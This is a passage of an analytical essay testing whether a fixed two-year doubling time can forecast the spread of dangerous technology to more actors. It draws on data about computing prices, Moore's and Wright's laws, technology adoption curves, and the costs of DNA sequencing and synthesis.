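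Cost is the measure most relevant to the argument about dangerous technology spreading to more actors, but it is also the hardest to estimate. Nordhaus looked at the price of computation alone and found that it halved every 1.2 years from 1990 to 2002. The official US price index for personal computers, which tries to adjust for quality, implies a halving time of about 2.4 years from 1990 to 2004. The two figures differ partly because a computer's price covers more than computation. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, and Nordhaus thinks the other parts were probably not getting cheaper as quickly.

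The number of computers in use grew more slowly still. Koomey and colleagues put it at 2.1 million personal computers in 1980, 23 million in 1985, 247 million in 1996, 478 million in 2000 and 1.2 billion in 2008. The doubling time lengthened from 1.4 years in the early 1980s to six years after 2000, while the price of computation kept halving in little more than a year. These are counts of machines, not people, and owning a computer takes no special skill. But if access to such a useful and harmless product grew this much more slowly than the price of computation fell, a forecaster can't assume that the number of actors doubles whenever a price halves.

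### Why the doubling lasted

Transistor counts, speed and energy efficiency improved together for so long because shrinking transistors improved all three. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30% smaller and lower the voltage by the same proportion, it takes up half the area, switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. Twice as many transistors then fit on the chip without making it hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who worked out the rules in the 1970s. Moore had already noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit of area.

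Physics made the improvement possible, but its regular timing owed a lot to business. Mollick argues that competition from Japan fixed the pace around 1980. Before then, a few American firms made most memory chips, and if they ran late, so did the whole generation. With the 64K memory chip, most American firms tried to get ahead by using techniques intended for the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Prices of new memory chips fell so fast that latecomers lost money, so companies learned to aim for the expected date instead of something more ambitious. The industry later wrote such dates into roadmaps. In an interview quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore said his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

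The two-year doubling time in computer hardware may partly reflect the industry's planning cycle. If so, it is weak evidence about the pace of progress in fields where nobody coordinates suppliers around a common schedule.

Keeping to the schedule also took more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is about one doubling of research effort every ten years over roughly four decades. In their framework, growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If the number of researchers had stayed fixed while productivity halved every decade, a two-year doubling time would have become four years after the first decade. The steady trend in transistors therefore depended on exponential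 growth in research effort, and a forecast that extends the trend assumes that this growth will continue too.

### The slowdown

Speed was the first of the four to stop improving. Dennard scaling requires voltage to fall as transistors shrink, and engineers had trouble getting it below about one volt. The insulating layer inside each transistor also became so thin, at fewer than seven atoms, that current leaked through it. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when processor clock speeds stopped rising.

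The industry's forecasters were slow to recognize power limits as the cause. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* reviews successive editions of the semiconductor roadmap. Until 2000, the roadmap assumed that clock speed would double with every chip generation, with smaller transistors and design changes each contributing a factor of 1.4. The 2001 edition dropped this assumption, but the roadmap did not cite power limits as a reason until 2007.

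Gains in energy efficiency slowed as well. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reanalyzed his 2011 data and found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. This slowdown was not visible in the 1.6-year doubling time for the whole period. New data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched the slower trend almost exactly.

The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers that switch by moving electrons could become 100 billion times more efficient. Koomey and colleagues calculated that efficiency had risen 40,000-fold by 2009, which leaves about 21 doublings. These would take 33 years at the old rate and 55 at the newer one.

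Progress in the fastest supercomputers slowed more sharply. By Nordhaus's figures, the leading machine became 4,700 times faster between June 1993 and November 2006, a doubling every 1.1 years. Koomey, in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, reports a doubling every year from 2002 to 2009 and every 2.3 years in the decade after that. Supercomputers also get faster when governments buy more processors, so this record reflects spending as well as technology.

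Transistor counts held up best, and people who predicted an end to their growth have a poor record. According to Fortune (2024), some experts expected progress to stop in 2010 and others in 2020, but chipmakers kept advancing past both dates. The intervals between new manufacturing processes did get longer. In 2004 Intel planned a new process every two years, but it later took about five years to get from its "14-nanometre" process in 2014 to volume production of its "10-nanometre" one. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 5-nanometre generation in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre at the end of 2025. As of 2026, the industry's generations are therefore nearly three years apart.

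Extending the earlier calculation to 2024 gives a similar result. NVIDIA's B200 processor of that year has 208 billion transistors, 351 times as many as the Itanium 2 had in 2004, which is one doubling every 2.4 years. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, and counting only one of them gives a doubling every 2.7 years. In 2004 Dave Epstein, a member of *Microprocessor Report*'s editorial board, suggested that the doubling time grows by six months every decade, from one year in 1970. That schedule implies a doubling about every three years from 2004 to 2024. He was right that the interval would lengthen, but his schedule was somewhat too pessimistic.

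Whether Moore's law still holds depends partly on cost. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* records that in September 2022 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered it dead, while Intel's, Pat Gelsinger, did not. Huang was defending the price of new graphics cards and complained that silicon wafers had become much more expensive. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and a company can double the transistors without keeping the cost down. If a chip with twice the transistors also costs twice as much, the cost per transistor has not fallen.

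In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that computation as a whole was still getting cheaper after accounting for new types of chip and for cloud computing, which lets customers rent machines. They found that the price decline had slowed only since the mid-2010s. Specialised AI chips have a separate price record, which belongs in the discussion of other inputs to AI.

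### Have doubling times shortened over the century?

Kurzweil claimed that computing power per dollar doubled every three years in the early 20th century and every year by the end of it, and the 2018 draft makes a similar claim about electronics. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade estimates allow a test of these claims. He reports continuous rates, which the table converts to halving times.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost per computation (continuous rate) | Halving time |
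|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

Kurzweil's doubling time for the end of the century is about right, but his three-year figure for its beginning is far too short. Doubling every three years from 1900 to 1940 would have made computation about 10,000 times cheaper, but Nordhaus finds that computing capability improved perhaps tenfold between the skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. His early data are rough, with estimates for the same machine differing by up to a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference. This improvement came before electronic computing, since the first vacuum-tube computers in his data date from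 1942.

After 1945 the series doesn't accelerate smoothly either. Costs fell very quickly with the first electronic computers, then more slowly in each of the next three decades. An observer in 1985 would have concluded that doubling times were getting longer. Costs then began to fall faster again, and Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown. Energy efficiency gives even less support to the claim, since it doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, faster than in any later period except the changeover to transistors.

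These swings are large enough to change a forecast of catastrophe. In the base case of 100 actors, if the number of actors doubled as often as the cost of computation halved, the median date would be about eight years away at the 1985–1995 rate and 23 years away at the rate of the previous decade.

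## How fast other technologies improve

A forecaster needs to know how often other technologies improve as quickly as computer hardware before applying a hardware doubling time to a laboratory technique or a weapon.

### The costs of 66 technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. The cost of 53 of them fell at a statistically significant rate. The paper reports each rate as μ, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. The table converts some of these rates to halving times.

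| Technology | μ | Cost halves in |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.8 years |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Laser diodes | −0.36 | 1.9 years |
| Polyester fibre | −0.12 | 5.8 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 6.9 years |
| Cars (US) | −0.08 | 8.7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −0.04 | 17 years |
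| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 35 years |

Only the first five of the 66 technologies (8%) halve in cost within two years. Four are electronic hardware, and the other is DNA sequencing. The next fastest, polyester fibre, takes almost six years. The median halving time among the 53 improving technologies is about ten years. Using that as the doubling time in the base case of 100 actors would put the median date of catastrophe 56 years away instead of 16.

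The 13 technologies without significant improvement include petrol, crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive, and for several decades experts' forecasts of its cost were too low by about a factor of three. The price of solar modules, by contrast, fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, halving every five years on average. The two technologies are almost the same age, so age could not have predicted this difference: the first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958.

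Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, so 8% is not the chance that a randomly chosen technology halves in cost every two years. Most of their series are for industrial chemicals, and many of those stop in 1972 because they come from a book published that year. They also could not adjust for quality. A television counts as one television however good its picture is, which makes progress in consumer goods look slower than it was. Still, a product with a ten-year halving time would have to improve in quality by about a third every year to match the two-year rate.

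Their discussion of coal power raises a different problem for forecasts of falling costs. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. However cheap the power stations become, the total cannot fall below the cost of the fuel. The same limit applies to any project in which some costs fall and others don't. Suppose 90% of a project's cost halves every two years and the remaining 10% stays constant. After ten years the total has fallen about eightfold instead of 32-fold, and it can never fall more than tenfold. The doubling time of the fastest-improving component is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the whole project.

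### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate. After a bad year the cost resumes its fall from the new, higher level and has no tendency to return to the old trend line. Many forecasters instead draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treat each departure from it as temporary, which makes the distant future look more certain than it is.

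To forecast τ years ahead from m past yearly changes, they extend the average past rate. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in estimating μ, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong slope makes the forecast less accurate every year. The formula omits a small correction for estimating K as well. The table gives the results for ten years. The ranges are one standard error either way, so the outcome should fall inside them about two-thirds of the time.

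| Technology | K | Past yearly changes | Halvings in ten years | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.24 | 37 | 7.2 ± 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.7 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | 12 | 12.1 ± 5.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 0.15 | 33 | 1.4 ± 0.8 | 4.5 to 15 years |

Estimates of how long the cost of DNA sequencing takes to halve vary widely because the cost changed erratically and the record is short. If the number of actors doubled as often as the cost of sequencing halved, the median date in the base case would be 5.6 to 12 years away.

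Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data. From each possible date, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually rapid progress tends to precede another, so the shocks cancel out more slowly than independent shocks would. Their correction for this widens the ten-year range to ±1.7 halvings for transistors and ±6.8 for DNA sequencing, whose average halving time could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.9 years. They also found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of their series were long enough to test this.

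Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

By that relationship, a technology whose cost halves every two years would typically have a K of about 0.28. A forecaster with 20 past yearly changes should then expect 5 ± 1.6 halvings in the next ten years, or an average halving time of 1.5 to 2.9 years, even before allowing for autocorrelation. If the number of actors doubled as often as the cost halved, the median date in the base case would be 13 to 22 years away. So even a forecaster who has correctly measured a two-year halving time cannot assume it will hold for the next decade.

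### Rates inferred from patents

Cost records exist for few technologies, and those few may be unusual. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to fill the gap with about five million patents granted in the United States between 1976 and 2015. Patent offices classify each patent under both an American and an international system, and Singh and colleagues defined a technology as the overlap between a class in one and a class in the other. For example, the overlap between two classes for combustion engines contains about 20,000 patents. They kept every overlap with at least 100 patents, which left 1,757 "domains" covering 97% of the patents.

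Next they needed a rate of improvement for each domain. Patents cite earlier patents, so the citations form a network, and a central patent is one that often lies on the paths connecting other patents. Singh and colleagues compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in randomised versions of the network, which removed differences due to age and field. This gave a score between 0 and 1. For 30 technologies with measured rates of improvement, they fitted a formula linking the average score X to the yearly rate k:

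k = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × a small statistical correction

They then applied the formula to all 1,757 domains. Each increase of 0.11 in the average score doubles the estimated rate. The reasoning is that central technologies can borrow more from advances made elsewhere. In earlier work by Triulzi and others, a closely related score correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate, accounting for about 64% of the variation.

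More than 60% of the domains had an estimated rate below 12.5% a year (a doubling time longer than 5.5 years). Only 201 domains, or 11%, exceeded the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues take as the rate of Moore's law (doubling every 1.9 years). That share is close to the 8% in Farmer and Lafond's collection, although theirs is based on costs and Singh and colleagues inferred performance from citations. The fast domains are also of the same kind in both studies. Of the 174 domains in computing and communications, 106 (61%) exceeded the Moore's law rate, compared with about 6% of the rest.

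The share depends on how one counts technologies. Candles and coat hangers each count as one domain, and so does the whole field of semiconductor devices, with 234,000 patents. Among the 50 domains with the most patents, 19 beat the Moore's-law rate, all of them in electronics, optics, computing or communications. Improvement that fast is rare across all domains but fairly common in those with the most patents. Even so, the number of patents in a domain accounted for only about 2% of the variation in rates across all domains.

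The estimates for individual domains deserve much less confidence than the overall distribution. The fastest-improving domain is network management for client-server software, at an estimated 228.8% a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months and improving almost nine-billion-fold in a decade. The 20 fastest domains all involve software. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance in the software field over long periods, so there is little to check these estimates against.

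Singh and colleagues' sixth-largest patent domain covers the use of enzymes to make, detect and copy biological molecules, which is central to genetic engineering. They estimate that it improves by 5.6% a year, a doubling time of about 12 years. Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of DNA sequencing fell 15 times as fast. Both figures could be right, because a domain of 59,000 patents can contain a few techniques that improve rapidly and many that hardly change. Sequencing machines also depend on optics, chips and software, and many of the patents behind them may belong to other domains. "The doubling time of biotechnology" is therefore too vague to use in a forecast. The median date in the base case would be about eight years away if the number of actors doubled at the sequencing rate, and 66 years away if it doubled at the rate for the enzyme domain.

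### Improvement with time or with output

A doubling time assumes that progress depends on how much time has passed. The main alternative, Wright's law, is older than Moore's law and ties progress to how much has been produced. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright plotted the labour cost of an aeroplane against the total number built and found that the cost fell by the same proportion each time the total doubled (Phenomenal World, 2023). The usual explanation for this pattern, also called the experience curve, is that firms get better at making something as they make more of it.

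Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for predicting technology costs on 62 technologies, using earlier data to forecast later costs that were already known. Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative output grows, did best. A formula in which costs fall at a constant rate over time came close behind. A formula based on each year's output, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. One that combined time with cumulative output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast accuracy varied only about a tenth as much between the remaining formulas as between technologies.

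The two leading laws, Moore's and Wright's, perform alike because cumulative output usually grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially. If cost falls at a continuous rate a and cumulative output grows at a rate g, cost is proportional to output raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. For example, if a product's cost halves every two years and its cumulative output doubles every year, each doubling of output cuts the cost by 29%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) adds random shocks to this derivation and shows that when output grows steadily, even the expected forecast errors are identical. Only data from technologies with erratic output could distinguish the two laws, and few of the 51 products in the study had erratic output.

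The laws predict different costs when investment slows. Suppose yearly output of the product just described stays at its current level. If cost depends only on time, it keeps halving every two years. If it depends only on cumulative output, the next halving takes 4.3 years and the one after that takes 17, because each needs four times as much cumulative output as the last. The table shows the total fall in cost over ten years.

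| What lowers the cost | Cumulative output doubles every year | Yearly output stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| Time and output equally | 32-fold | 9-fold |
| Output alone | 32-fold | 2.8-fold |

Testing which row is right is hard because low prices also raise output by attracting buyers. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found an exception in the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because of the fighting, not because prices had fallen. According to Our World in Data, prices fell faster as output surged and more slowly once demand shrank. Singh and colleagues report that, in the same research, experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in prices. That supports the middle row, at least for military goods in wartime.

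Other findings are mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite research that counts against Wright's law, in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where the yearly number of patents, used there as a measure of experience, did not grow exponentially. But *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses* examined eight energy-related technologies and found that, at some point, the costs of five began to fall faster with each doubling of output. For several of the technologies, such changes coincided with public investment or programmes to encourage use. Costs can also rise with experience, and *The structure of technological learning* (2026) gives nuclear reactors as a case of this "negative learning".

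If output matters even half as much as time, a forecast with a fixed doubling time depends on an unstated assumption about markets. Shovelain and Turchin's proposed remedy, a limited number of licensed actors, would then also slow the fall in price by shrinking the market, which they did not account for. The effect would be small for a dangerous tool built from ordinary parts, because the civilian market for those parts would keep growing.

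More recent tests mostly concern energy. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used methods already tested on the past costs of more than 50 technologies, and noted that most earlier energy models had overestimated the cost of renewables. A review, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgment with forecasts from both laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so extrapolation is not consistently too cautious or too bold.

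### When the number of users levels off

The number of people who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as the market fills. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled adoption records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their curves have very similar shapes.

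The curve that fits best has a growth rate of

k × (1 − (Y/L)^(2/3))

where Y is the current level of use, L is the level at which growth stops, and k is the growth rate at the start. The doubling time therefore lengthens from the beginning. If it is two years when almost nobody has the technology, it is 2.5 years when use has reached 10% of the final level and 5.4 years when it has reached half.

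Singh and colleagues reject S-curves for performance, arguing that they describe single products or firms and disappear over the long run. They can be right even if adoption follows an S-curve, because performance measures how good or cheap a technology is, not how many people use it. A price can keep halving long after the number of users has stopped growing, which makes adoption the more relevant record for a forecast of catastrophe.

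Adoption forecasts are fairly accurate given how little data they start from. When Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast from the point at which a technology had reached 5% of its final level, their central estimates were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. But they tested only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated final level, so failures and slow starters are missing. This also weakens their finding that recent technologies have spread faster than old ones, because a recent technology that spreads slowly has not yet reached 80% and cannot appear in the data.

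The final level of an S-curve is the hardest part to estimate early on. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) reports that solar power's growth still looks almost exponential, so it could be at anything from 0.3% to 14% of its eventual level, a nearly 50-fold range. In the base case, even a tenfold difference in the ceiling on actors could move the median date from 73 years to 17. The paper also shows that standard S-curve fitting methods tend to place the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist until 30% of the curve is visible. A forecaster who sees growth begin to slow may therefore conclude too early that the danger has a low limit.

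Growth may come in phases rather than follow a single smooth curve. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) finds that wind and solar power grow in an early burst, then enter a long period of roughly steady additions that speed up and slow down in pulses. Measures based on these phases forecast past growth better than fitted S-curves did. Steady additions are linear growth, and assuming linear growth in the base case moved the median date from 16 years to 51.

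## Prices and productivity in biotechnology

DNA sequencing improved faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection, and the 2018 draft treats this as evidence that biotechnology keeps up with computing. But sequencing only reads DNA. Engineering an organism also requires writing DNA, putting it into a living cell and testing what it does there. Reading, writing and testing have not become cheaper at the same rate.

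### Reading and writing DNA

A DNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, whose order carries genetic information. The human genome is about 3 billion bases long. DNA normally consists of two matching strands, so biologists also measure its length in base pairs.

Sequencing means finding the order of the bases. The most common machines read huge numbers of fragments at once, each about 75 to 150 bases long. Laboratories usually read every part of a human genome about 30 times to catch errors. Software then fits the fragments together by comparing them with a known genome.

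Synthesis means making DNA to order. Manufacturers start with short single strands called oligonucleotides, or oligos, which they build one base at a time. The older method grows each strand in its own small column. A newer method grows hundreds of thousands of different strands on a single chip, or array, in much smaller amounts. To make a whole gene, which may be thousands of base pairs long, the manufacturer joins many short strands and then sequences the product to check for mistakes. Longer genes are harder to make because each added base can introduce an error. In the trade magazine GEN (2016), Devin Leake of the synthesis company Gen9 wrote that people had sequenced 3,000 times more DNA than they had built.

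### Carlson's curves

Rob Carlson compiled the best-known record of these prices. He began in 2000 as a research fellow in Berkeley, while trying to forecast biotechnology several decades ahead. He called people to ask how much time and effort they spent on sequencing, and searched journals and technical notes for figures on machines. When he submitted the results for publication, a reviewer was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". Carlson concedes that his data were thin. He published them in 2003, and a 2006 article in *The Economist* helped make "Carlson curves" the usual name for them.

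His published table gives prices in dollars per base. The last column below applies these rates to the base case of 100 actors, assuming the number of actors doubles each time the price halves.

| Product | Period | Price per base | Halving time | Median date of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | 2003–2012 | 5 cents to 0.00016 cents | 0.6 years | 6 years |
| Gene synthesis | 2003–2017 | $4 to 2 cents | 1.8 years | 15 years |
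| Short strands made in columns | 2003–2017 | 15 cents to 5 cents | 8.8 years | 51 years |

The price of gene synthesis matches the two-year assumption well, but only on average. It halved every 1.8 years from 2003 to 2009, every 3.6 years from 2009 to 2014, and every year from 2014 to 2017.

The figure for short strands depends heavily on how they are made. In an update on his blog, synthesis (2025), Carlson puts the price of strands made on arrays between $0.00001 and $0.001 a base, and says that reliable data are hard to find. If arrays were full substitutes for columns, the price would have halved every 1.6 to 3 years since 2003. But they are not, because they produce tiny amounts, often of lower quality. Even so, the 8.8-year figure understates progress for a customer who needs small amounts of many different strands.

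Carlson also tracks productivity, which he defines as the number of DNA bases one person can read or write in a day with machines on the market. Between 1997 and 2007, reading productivity rose from 422,000 bases a day to 200 million, doubling every 1.1 years. Writing productivity rose from about 15,000 to 2.5 million, doubling every 1.4 years. The price of short DNA strands fell much more slowly, halving every 3.8 years between 2000 and 2006.

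One reason for the gap is that output per person leaves out the cost of the machines. Carlson explains his estimate in a 2007 post collected with *On DNA and Transistors*. The manufacturer's staff told him that one synthesiser could make about 500,000 bases a day, which he thought was twice the realistic figure. He assumed that one person could run 16 synthesisers and settled on a total of 2.5 million bases a day. At $300,000 each, the machines would have cost nearly $5 million. His productivity curve therefore describes a well-equipped company much better than someone working alone.

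### The fall in sequencing costs and the plateau

Carlson no longer collects his own data on sequencing costs and recommends the series kept by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The series covers the large sequencing centres that the institute funds. It includes the cost of labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years, but leaves out most of the cost of interpreting the results.

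The series has a sharp break in January 2008, when the centres switched from refinements of the method Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s to a new generation of machines. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's figures, gives a cost per human genome of $95 million in September 2001, about $3 million in January 2008 and about $500 in 2022. Carlson's 2012 price, equivalent to about $4,800 a genome, divides the period from 2008 to 2022 in two.

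| Period | Cost of a human genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to January 2008 | $95 million to $3 million | 1.3 years |
| January 2008 to 2012 | $3 million to $4,800 | about 0.5 years |
| 2012 to 2022 | $4,800 to $500 | about 3 years |

The first row overstates the older machines' progress because the $3 million figure already reflects the switch. Over the whole series, the cost of sequencing fell 190,000-fold, or one halving every 1.2 years, but it rarely fell at that average rate. A forecaster who measured the trend in 2012 and extended it, with the cost halving every six months, would have expected a genome to cost less than a cent by 2022.

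The cost of raw data plateaued in the same way. Biocompare's *Cutting the Cost of Sequencing* cites the institute's figures for the cost of sequencing a million bases, which was about $1,000 in 2004, 10 cents in 2011 and close to one cent more recently. The cost fell 10,000-fold in the first seven years and only about tenfold after that.

Carlson's table appears to contradict this. His sequencing price stays at $0.0000016 a base from 2012 to 2014, then is exactly a thousand times lower from 2015 to 2017. He doesn't explain the drop, and the lower figure is almost certainly a mistake, which could have come from typing an exponent of −9 instead of −6. It would put a finished genome at $4.80, about a hundredth of what the institute's centres were paying seven years later. If the figure referred to raw data, reading a genome 30 times over would have cost about $144 in 2015, still far below the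 $1,000 that manufacturers were advertising. The price chart in Carlson (2018), *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA*, runs to about 2017, but its scale goes no lower than $0.0000001, some 60 times higher than the suspect figure. The halving times above leave out the three suspect values.

The institute's own series is now out of date. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2026) ended in 2022 when the site archived it in July 2026. Newer figures come mostly from companies that sell sequencing machines. Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022) reported that Illumina, which then had about 80% of the market, expected its new machines to cut the cost from about $600 to $200. Its competitor Ultima Genomics offered an $80 genome in February 2025, 20% below its previous price (Ultima Genomics,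 2025), and announced a $60 genome in October 2026 (Ultima Genomics, 2026). Another competitor, Element Biosciences, announced a $100 genome in February 2026, according to Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026).

These headline prices are not comparable with the institute's $500. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs*, itself a manufacturer's article, explains that the "$1,000 genome" price covered only the chemicals used in sequencing. Labour, sample preparation, data storage, analysis and the machine cost extra. In 2026 Illumina listed a more detailed type of genome at $395, including all supplies and analysis. Human Longevity (2026) sold genome sequencing to the public for $599, slightly more than a large research centre spent on a genome in 2022.

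The low prices also depend on large volumes. The machines that Ultima Genomics (2026) introduced in February cost $850,000 to $1.25 million, and the larger one can sequence more than 60,000 genomes a year. The advertised price of a genome has fallen from Illumina's $1,000 in 2014 to $60, halving about every three years. The rate since 2012 is about the same in the institute's figures.

### Gene synthesis after 2017

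For DNA synthesis, Carlson's 2025 update reports no new machines and no relevant performance figures since 2008. He had earlier noted alongside his table that new machines might be on sale whose output he had not calculated. Progress could have continued without appearing in the record, because synthesis companies build machines for their own use and keep the details secret. Carlson's 2018 chapter cites a report that one company, Agilent, was making more than 30 billion bases of single-stranded DNA a day, but he did not know how many arrays it used. Without such details, outsiders cannot calculate a doubling time for these companies' productivity.

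Published prices for ordinary synthetic genes have hardly changed in years. Twist Bioscience's *Gene Synthesis* price list for 2026 starts at 7 cents per base pair for gene fragments and 9 cents for cloned genes, which the company has copied in bacteria and checked for errors. The company's 2020 prospectus, reproduced in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*, lists the same two prices. Adjusted for inflation, both have fallen by perhaps a fifth.

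Twist's stated error rate for its fragments fell from one in 3,000 base pairs to one in 7,500, which raised the share of error-free copies of a 1,500-base-pair fragment from about 61% to 82%. Delivery now takes two to four working days instead of six to nine. These are real gains, but they are much smaller than the three price halvings that a two-year halving time would have produced over six years.

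Other suppliers charge about the same. Elegen, one of the competitors, lists a lowest price of 7 cents per base pair for all four companies covered in its *See How We Compare* (2026). Elegen cut its own price by 25% to 15 cents in March 2025 and to 7 cents in January 2026, for DNA that it says contains about one error in 70,000 base pairs. Competition is therefore still lowering the price of longer and more accurate DNA, while the cheapest products stay at 7 cents.

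Carlson's price of 2 cents a base for 2017 is lower than any of these, partly because he halves the price per base pair to get a price per base, since a base pair contains two bases. That conversion turns 7 cents into 3.5 cents. The remaining gap may reflect discounts for large orders, which he would hear about in interviews but which price lists don't show. If the price fell from $4 in 2003 to 3.5 cents in 2026, it halved every 3.4 years. With the unconverted price of 7 cents, it halved every 3.9 years. Adding nine years of data therefore roughly doubles the estimated halving time for the one product that had seemed to follow a two-year rule.

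Forecasts from inside the industry were much too optimistic. Leake expected Gen9's methods, once fully implemented, to cut the cost to a fraction of a cent per base pair. The head of another firm, Cambrian Genomics, suggested that costs would immediately fall 100,000-fold. By 2018 Carlson was listing both companies among those that had gone bankrupt or been bought.

### Why Carlson does not call it a law

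Carlson has warned against treating his curves as a biological Moore's law since at least 2006. His main reason is that customers use DNA and transistors differently. A better phone needs more transistors, so chipmakers could halve the price of a transistor and still earn more by selling far more of them. A company that makes a drug in engineered yeast needs only one correct DNA sequence. It may order many versions while developing the product, but afterwards the yeast copies the DNA itself. Cheaper synthesis therefore does not reliably create enough new demand to pay for the next improvement.

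The amount of synthetic DNA sold can grow without an increase in the number of buyers. A survey that Carlson cites put worldwide sales of synthetic genes at only $137 million in 2014, and he thought the total had barely grown in a decade. If revenue was nearly constant, the amount of DNA sold must have risen about as fast as the price fell. Yet a single contract between Twist and the biotechnology company Ginkgo covered 100 million bases, which Ginkgo equated to 10% of the world gene market in 2015. A forecaster who estimated the number of actors from the number of bases sold would mistake that one order for thousands of new actors.

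The price may also be a poor measure of the technology. Carlson reports that synthesis companies often sold DNA for less than it cost to make, either to attract other business or to keep their factories busy, and that many of them failed. Prices can rise when such companies run out of money or lose their competitors, and Carlson sees "no technological determinism here". In a post from about 2014, he argued that the price of short DNA strands mostly covered rent, wages and equipment, so cheaper chemicals would not reduce it much.

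Nobody coordinates the pace of progress in biotechnology. Carlson regards Moore's law, by contrast, as Intel's business plan, and he repeats a second-hand story that Gordon Moore said the company could have gone faster. The history of competition with Japan suggests that Intel had less control than this, but the contrast with biotechnology still holds. Sequencing became cheap after 2006, when several companies with different technologies competed. Its price levelled off when Illumina came to dominate the market, and the latest cuts came after new competitors arrived. Carlson expects prices to move in steps as technologies and competitors appear, which fits this record better than any constant halving time.

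Although he is a careful observer with good contacts in the industry, these steps have led him to both overestimate and underestimate progress. In 2006 he guessed that progress would be at least as fast as his curves showed, because biology needs no billion-dollar factories. In 2016 he wrote that gene prices were falling by only about 5% a year, a halving time of more than 13 years, but his later table shows a fivefold fall between 2014 and 2016.

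### What cheaper DNA buys

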